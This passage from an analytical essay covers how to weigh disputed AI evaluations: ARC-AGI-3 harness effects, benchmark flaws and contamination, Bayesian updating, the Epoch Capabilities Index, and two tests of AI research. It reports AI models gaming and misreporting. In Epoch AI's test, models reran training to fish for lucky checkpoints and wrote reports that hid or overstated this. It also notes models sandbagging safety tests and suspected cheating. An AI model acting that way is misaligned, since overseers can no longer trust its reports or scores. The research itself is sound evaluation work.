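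The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2 percent. But the public games are easier than the private ones. If the settings had improved Sol's official score by the same factor, that score would have been about 22 percent, still below Opus 5's. François Chollet, who cofounded ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue".

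ARC Prize has since tested OpenAI's models in both a standard and an adapted setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one adds OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra, and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

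| Model | Standard setup | Adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best standard result. The adapted run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

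The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because each model has the same minimal interface and must choose for itself what to write down. It is also better for measuring progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although those numbers come from different setups. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8, which is still about an eightfold rise. The standard setup has also changed slightly. When Opus 4.8 took the record with 1.5 percent, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward, so the rise since March may be partly due to the new wording.

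The adapted score is a better guide to what a customer or an attacker could get out of the model, because any developer can switch on the same features. Other scaffolds can raise scores too. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its open-source scaffold, more than three times the model's official score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's own competition with 72.56 percent. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but Tufa Labs prepared its system for these games, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability.

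None of these numbers shows that a model has human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize declined to draw that conclusion from GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. It did concede that it had been wrong to expect AI to need more exploration than people even in games the AI solved. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

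The March scores were accurate for those models on that setup, and newer models have since scored higher. The conclusion that frontier AI could hardly play such games was too broad even then, as the 97.1 percent score on a single game suggested.

### How common the flaws are

Wider surveys give a better idea of how often such problems occur. In their review of 445 papers, Bean and colleagues found vague definitions and too few statistical tests. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), about half of the benchmarks were meant to test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define it. The institute gives examples of errors in both directions. A model may solve a logic puzzle but get too low a score because the test demands a complicated answer format. People may also credit a model with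 a doctor's expertise because it does well on multiple-choice medical exams, although these cover only a small part of a doctor's work.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a Stanford team looked for faulty questions in nine widely used benchmarks. The team used statistics to flag questions on which models' answers formed an unusual pattern. A language model then helped explain what might be wrong, and experts checked. Up to 84 percent of the flagged questions had evident flaws. That figure measures how accurate the flags were, not what share of all questions is faulty. For the mathematics test GSM8K, the team cites an earlier estimate that about 5 percent of questions are invalid.

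*Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarizes this work and reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. That figure apparently comes from the share of bad questions in one benchmark, not the share of all benchmarks that are invalid. The article also shows how small errors can affect a ranking. One grader accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the team revised a benchmark. FrontierMath's errors left the rankings similar because most models failed the faulty problems alike, but errors that affect one model's style of answer more than another's can reorder the rankings.

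Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found little evidence that contamination changed how models ranked on four older benchmarks. They used existing results from 47 public models on 3,691 questions to compare performance on the original questions and reworded versions. A model that has memorized a question without having the skill it tests should do better on the original wording. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. Two separate checks both showed contamination favoring one model over the others in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

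Xiao and Cheng also showed that their method could find contamination when it was there. They applied it to models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and they estimated an average gain of 18.7 percentage points. One of those models fell 17 places on GSM8K when they ranked it by the reworded questions. A null result is much stronger evidence after such a check, and few of the null results in earlier cases had one.

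The finding has limits that matter for current models. The 47 models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era and range from weak to strong, so their overall order would be hard to change. Forecasters usually care about a few leading models with similar scores, and among those a move of three places could change the leader. Leaked fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, helped some models much more than others. The method also cannot detect contamination that helps every model equally. Xiao and Cheng therefore rely on earlier studies for the claim that contamination inflates public models' scores. Those studies report inflation of anywhere from a few points to twenty.

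Rewording test questions can't reveal contamination in a model that has trained on reworded versions, and such training may be common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found that every problem in one programming benchmark, and 76 percent of those in another, had at least one training example with essentially the same task in different words. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

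They then trained models on artificial duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate they had estimated for natural data. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In related experiments, most of the gains did not carry over to similar benchmarks, so the models had become better at the test without becoming much better at the ability it measures. This complicates Xiao and Cheng's second check, which replaced the old questions with new ones of the same kind, because training on the old questions may make the new ones easier too.

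Keeping a benchmark's questions private may not keep it useful. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarizes a study of 60 benchmarks that judged half of them saturated, meaning roughly that they no longer separate the best models. The main factors were age and a small number of questions, and private test sets gave no robust protection. The digest also mentions evidence that some models deliberately underperform in safety tests. More tokens or better tools would not necessarily correct those low scores.

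### What made a critique hold

The strongest critics redid some of the measurements. Martínez reran the bar exam questions and recalculated the percentile, and the MIT students repeated part of the curriculum test without worked examples or retries. The Erdős problems didn't require a rerun, because one earlier paper is enough to show that a solution isn't new.

A rerun is most informative if it changes only the suspected flaw. When OpenAI changed the memory settings on ARC-AGI-3, it kept the same model and games, so the difference in score measures the effect of those settings. The Spanish team that repeated Apple's puzzles used a different model, so its results could only narrow Apple's claim.

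Critics also have to show that the flaw is large enough. Apple's token limit explained the failures on the tallest towers but not those on much smaller ones. In the ARC-AGI-3 rerun, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Before the change, Sol was 34.7 points below the estimated human average on the public games (48 − 13.3). The new settings added 25 points, so they closed

25 / 34.7 ≈ 72 percent

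of the gap. Memory was therefore the main reason the model trailed the average tester in that run, though not the only one. FrontierMath's faulty problems pass a similar test, because they predict GPT-5.4 Pro's old score to within about three points.

Finding a flaw doesn't settle which explanation is right, and critics can make the errors they are looking for. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 multiple-choice questions and reported that the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7 points, which they took as a sign of memorization. But GPT-4o did better on one reworded version, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 percent on the original questions, close to guessing among four options. In a separate test, R1 never reproduced a missing word exactly. They attribute this pattern to an unusual form of memory. A fault in how the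 software ran the model or read its answers seems more likely, and they needed to rule that out first.

The better critiques also stated which findings still held. Martínez rejected GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam but not the claim that it passed. METR distrusted the numbers in its follow-up but still judged that AI probably saved developers more time than in the first trial. Lawsen's comment on Apple's paper was full of errors, but the second version improved on the first by conceding that accuracy collapsed before the models reached the token limit. By contrast, anyone who took the withdrawn Erdős claim as proof that AI could only search the literature was drawing another unsupported conclusion.

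### Do skeptical and bullish findings fail differently?

In these cases, bullish and skeptical claims mostly failed in different ways. The bullish claims failed because the headline number left out a fact, such as who takes the bar exam in February, what was in the MIT prompts, or which Erdős solutions were already in print. Once someone found that fact, little of the original claim remained. Skeptical results more often survived in a narrower form. The models Apple tested did fail with eight disks, and few novices succeeded in the laboratory with or without AI. The mistake was to conclude from these results that the models could not succeed or that AI gave novices no help. The main exception is FrontierMath's apparent ceiling, because a faulty answer key undermined the measurement itself.

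As models improve, a careful skeptical finding goes out of date, while a bullish claim that was false when made can later look right. For example, AI did later solve open Erdős problems and match professional forecasters. A tally of who turned out to be right would therefore favor the bullish side even if both sides had used equally good methods.

Eight chosen cases can't show which kind of finding fails more often. Suppose there are 100 findings of each kind and 10 of each are wrong. If critics thoroughly check half of the bullish findings but only a fifth of the skeptical ones, they will on average expose five bullish errors and two skeptical ones, even though the error rates are the same. The cases also come mostly from organizations that published enough detail for outsiders to find the mistakes, so we can learn little from them about tests that companies keep private. To compare the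 error rates, someone would have to check random samples of both kinds equally thoroughly.

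## How a forecaster should weight a disputed evaluation

Between February and July 2026, anyone who used SWE-Bench Pro had to decide how much to trust it without knowing what OpenAI's audit would find. Forecasters are often in this position, because results usually come out long before anyone has checked them. Bayes' rule lets a forecaster give such a result partial weight.

### Allowing for an invalid test

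Let *v* be the probability that an evaluation is valid, meaning that its result depends on the capability in the way the evaluators intended. Suppose that on a valid test, a model succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has the capability and 0.1 if it doesn't. On an invalid test, success is equally likely either way, say 0.5. The forecaster doesn't know which kind of test this is, so the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier a success is if the capability exists) mixes the two:

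(0.9*v* + 0.5(1 − *v*)) / (0.1*v* + 0.5(1 − *v*))

If the test is certainly valid, the likelihood ratio for a success is 9. If the probability that it is valid, *v*, is 0.6, the ratio is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. The forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A prior of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43, and a success when *v* is 0.6 raises them to about 1.2. That is a probability of 55 percent, compared with 79 percent for a forecaster who trusts the test completely.

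A success is also evidence about whether the test was valid. Starting from a 30 percent prior, a valid test would produce a success 34 percent of the time and an invalid one 50 percent of the time, so a success lowers the probability that the test was valid from 60 to about 50 percent. Moving 60 percent of the way from 30 to 79, which gives about 60 percent, ignores this and is therefore too high. The perfect score on the MIT curriculum was similarly a reason to doubt the test.

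Doubt about validity also limits how much evidence any single result can provide. Even if a valid test never made a mistake, the ratio at *v* = 0.6 would be only 0.8/0.2 = 4. Beyond some point, checking whether the test is valid is more useful than reducing its error rate.

The right *v* depends on which claim the evaluation is used to support. A test might deserve a *v* of 0.9 as evidence that a model failed under certain conditions, but 0.3 as evidence that no AI could succeed. A benchmark with many broken tasks can still rank models correctly, so *v* is not simply the share of tasks that are sound. Published reviews of benchmarks are a rough starting point for choosing *v*. In October 2026, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

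The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 also need justification. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty are much more informative about models near that level than about others. If a problem is far too hard for both a capable model and a weaker one, both will fail, and the ratio will be close to 1 even on a flawless test.

### Known directions of error and shared flaws

The update changes when a forecaster knows which way an error pushes scores, as with leaked answers or a faulty answer key. The next table keeps the prior at 30 percent and *v* at 0.6, and changes only how often models pass the invalid tests.

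| If the test is invalid, models pass it | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time (errs high) | 48% | 7% |
| 50% of the time (no direction) | 55% | 13% |
| 10% of the time (errs low) | 71% | 17% |

When a test overstates what models can do, a success on it is weaker evidence of ability and a failure is stronger evidence of inability, because the model failed even though the test's errors favored it. The reverse is true of a test that understates what models can do, such as the first version of FrontierMath.

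A second result adds little if the same flaw could have produced both. Two successes on separate tests like the one in the example raise the probability to 78 percent. If the tests share a benchmark or grader, so that both are valid or both invalid, and an invalid pair always gives matching results, two successes raise it only to 59 percent, four points higher than one success does.

Benchmarks can measure the same thing even when their questions differ. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed results from a public leaderboard and found that standard statistical models extract one dominant factor, which seems to represent the size of the language model. High scores on five benchmarks may therefore all reflect size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability and predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks better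 than an existing method based on scaling.

### Belief and action

Whether to act on a forecast depends on how bad each kind of error would be, as well as on the probability. Suppose missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the dangerous capability exists, doing nothing has an expected loss of 9*p* and acting has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Acting has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds 1/(9 + 1), or 10 percent. This assumes the safeguards would prevent all the harm. If they would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to about 18 percent.

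A forecaster shouldn't raise a probability to be cautious, because the threshold for acting already reflects how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If a forecaster doubles every estimate to be safe, a company with a 10 percent threshold will act when the true probability is 5 percent, as though a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9 times. Someone else may use the same forecast to decide whether to rely on a model for medical advice, where overestimating the capability is the dangerous mistake.

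A dispute over validity matters when resolving it could move the probability across the threshold. In the example, a failure on a test with no known direction of error lowers the probability from 30 to 13 percent, which is still high enough to act. The failure would bring it below 10 percent only if *v* were above about 0.74. An audit could therefore change the decision here, but not if the probability had started at 2 percent.

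Developers' safety frameworks mostly define thresholds in terms of capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the company's Preparedness Framework to three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but concludes that none reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A company can decide to apply the safeguards for a highly capable model while it still doubts that the model is that capable, but it needs reliable evidence to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

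Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra bases this on METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who can't see that evidence should give the estimate a lower *v* than METR's investigators do.

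### Simpler policies

Weighting takes more work than a simple rule, so it is justified only if it predicts better. The following table compares average Brier scores (lower is better) across many hypothetical tests like the one in the first example. The capability exists in 30 percent of cases, and models pass invalid tests half the time. The forecaster who weights results always assumes that *v* is 0.6, even when the true share of valid tests is different.

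| Policy | 30% of tests valid | 60% valid | 90% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight results, assuming *v* = 0.6 | 0.212 | 0.168 | 0.124 |
| Trust every result fully | 0.280 | 0.196 | 0.112 |
| Set every result aside | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Trust successes fully, ignore failures | 0.271 | 0.209 | 0.148 |

Weighting necessarily does best in the middle column, where its assumption about *v* is correct, but a bad guess about *v* does little harm. When only 30 percent of the tests are valid, weighting does about as well as ignoring them, and when 90 percent are valid, it does only slightly worse than trusting them all.

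The best argument for setting disputed results aside is that it leaves no room for motivated reasoning, since a forecaster who dislikes a result can always find a reason to lower *v*. But this policy would let critics remove a result just by objecting to it, and it would leave the forecaster with a prior that may come from older evaluations nobody ever checked.

Treating successes as lower bounds and failures as weak evidence makes sense when evaluators may not have got the best out of a model. This may have happened in the official ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) also discusses. If invalid tests err low, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, a forecaster who follows this policy scores 0.170 in the imaginary world, slightly worse than the 0.155 scored by one who weights results and knows the direction of the error.

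Counting successes while ignoring failures can mislead a forecaster because some successes are false. If a model without the capability has a 10 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least one. After one false pass, a forecaster who ignores failures would raise the estimate and never lower it. Real successes can also be hard to identify. When METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on METR's choices about detection and treatment, presumably of suspected cheating.

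### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can also rely on an average of many benchmarks, so that no single dispute matters much. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates for models with results on at least four benchmarks. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

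expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Models that have taken different tests can be compared through the benchmarks and other models that link them. The scale is arbitrary and is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

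*Messier* (2026) provides the best evidence for an index like Epoch AI's. It fits a simpler model to its own collection of task-level results and compares the resulting ranking of 74 models with Epoch AI's. The two rankings closely agree, so the order of models doesn't seem to depend much on one organization's choices. This check can't detect an error that affects both collections in the same way.

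Averaging removes only errors that differ between benchmarks. If each of *n* scores has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging ten benchmarks with independent errors of 10 points gives an error of about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of about 7 points, and adding more benchmarks barely reduces it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize their models for benchmarks, which is one source of shared error. It limits another, the selective reporting of good results, by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Gringras and Salahshoor add that the index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings. This reduces the effect of weak elicitation but also keeps any high score that comes from luck or leakage.

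The index is also unsuitable for assessing some dangers. Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. A forecaster concerned with cyberattacks would learn more from Epoch AI's cyber index, which includes tests that the general index leaves out.

Even a good ranking of models doesn't easily translate into how much real work each can do. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam found that time horizons extrapolated from the index were far too long for real work. The index is therefore safer for judging whether one model is generally better than another than for estimating which jobs it can do.

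### Precaution when nobody can rule out danger

When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it followed a different policy, which is to act when the evidence can't rule out a serious danger. This policy guards against irreversible harm and gives developers a reason to run better tests, since weak evidence no longer counts in a model's favor.

Taken literally, a policy of acting unless danger is ruled out would apply to every model, because no test can bring the probability of danger to zero. The policy needs a probability threshold, and setting one requires judging how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If a missed danger does 999 times as much harm, it makes sense to act at a probability of 0.1 percent. Stating that ratio lets critics dispute it without exaggerating how likely the capability is.

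### Two skeptical tests of AI research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a new method for training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, with no internet access, to improve on a strong existing method for the later stage of training. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a technique developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

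On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier techniques. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after comparing scores at similar training times and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Owen's full report of the same title (2026) gives 2 percent for Fable 5.

Both models' write-ups suggested that they had done better. The models had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. The best of ten such runs will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), and Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats at all. Anyone who accepted the models' reports would have recorded two bullish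 results.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the published result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models apparently had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

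Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had people judge an agent's work instead of scoring it automatically. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

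The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but abandoned good ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the faults the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems.

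### What forecasters had expected

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent. They gave a 60 percent chance that the agents would produce some findings of interest to the original authors, and the agents did. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but people had to step in for only one software bug.

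Other forecasts of AI progress have also missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Economists: AI would save experienced programmers 39% of their time | They took 19% longer |
| Superforecasters and experts: 27% of novices with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks | 5% did |
| *AI 2027*: a detailed schedule of progress | Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of that pace |
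| Cotra: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | The forecast looked much too low by March |
| Human and AI forecasters: 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026 | AI solved one in November |
| Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher: AI would speed up AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI |

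The clearest overestimates are about what people achieve with AI's help, while several forecasts underestimated what AI can do on problems with checkable answers. This pattern comes from a few prominent forecasts, not a calibration study. The forecasters who gave a 5 percent probability for the Millennium Prize Problem were not necessarily badly calibrated, because events with that probability should happen one time in twenty. Mowshowitz draws the comparison in the last row, and the outcome there is itself an uncertain estimate. A forecaster could reasonably start from such predictions but should keep a wide range around them.

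### Updating on the two tests

Suppose the question is whether the best models of mid-2026 could produce original AI research worthy of a leading conference, given about a week and a few thousand dollars. The coauthors' 30 percent can serve as a rough prior. Even a capable model would often fail to match one particular successful idea in Epoch AI's test, so this example gives it a 50 percent chance of failing there. It also gives a capable model a 20 percent chance of two rejections in the other study, and an incapable model a 95 percent chance of failing each test. Both tests have a *v* of 0.7. An invalid test is assumed to understate capability, with capable and incapable models each failing it 90 percent of the time.

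Epoch AI's result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.935, or 0.66, and the two rejections have a ratio of 0.41/0.935, or 0.44. Together they lower the probability from 30 percent to about 11 percent. The tests had different graders, but the same weakness, such as poor agent software, could have made both invalid. If the tests are either both valid or both invalid, and an invalid pair always agrees, the probability falls only to about 14 percent.

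All these inputs are judgments, and *v* matters most for the decision. If we again treat the tests as independent, a forecaster who sets *v* at 0.9 for both gets 7 percent, and one who sets it at 0.5 gets 16 percent. With the nine-to-one costs used earlier, only the second would act. The two could agree on almost everything else about AI and still need to settle whether the tests were fair.

The main reasons to doubt the two findings are these:

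| Possible flaw | Test affected | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had already succeeded, and most human ideas don't | Epoch AI | Makes AI look worse than typical researchers |
| The published gain may be hard for anyone to reproduce in the same setup | Epoch AI | Makes AI look worse |
| Sol's 15 percent partly reflects methods it copied | Epoch AI | Makes AI look more inventive |
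| Reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own approach to the question | Kirgis and colleagues | Makes AI look worse |
| Researchers extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite | Kirgis and colleagues | Makes AI look more independent |
| Better software or larger budgets might help | Both | Makes AI look worse |
| The tests cover one training method and two papers | Both | Could go either way |

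Most of these flaws would make the findings too skeptical, but some matter more than others. Reviewer bias could easily explain a borderline rejection, but it is a weaker explanation for scores of 1 and 2, particularly when the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, along with the paper and logs from one of the runs, so other experts can judge for themselves. Comparing the models with a method that had already succeeded is a more serious flaw. In Epoch AI's test, two models didn't match one good human idea, but a human team with the same resources might often have failed too.

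By contrast, OpenAI says that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out the later stage of training for the smaller Luna model by itself, from what The Decoder calls "a fairly underspecified prompt". Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is entirely correct, it is consistent with both skeptical findings, because running a known kind of training process is mostly engineering. But it is strong evidence against concluding from the two tests that AI contributes little to AI research.

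### How soon newer models could overtake the findings

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises about 6 points in five months, which would correspond to slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon if the relationship from the index's launch still holds. The models in both tests came out by the summer of 2026, so either finding could be out of date by the end of the year.

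Some newer results point that way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 earned 65 percent of the available marks on tasks from Epoch AI's work, whereas AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier attempt. Progress in judgment is harder to assess. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but their research questions were mostly no better. It also cites an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" had doubled every three months since December 2025 and had passed a human expert baseline. But none of the AI-designed evaluations in METR's November tests was useful, which suggests that such judgment doesn't yet extend to all research.

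Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and stronger models, and Epoch AI also plans to repeat its test. Both tests need new unpublished work each time. Models that have already learned about SDPO might eventually match its gain, but that would not show they could have invented it.
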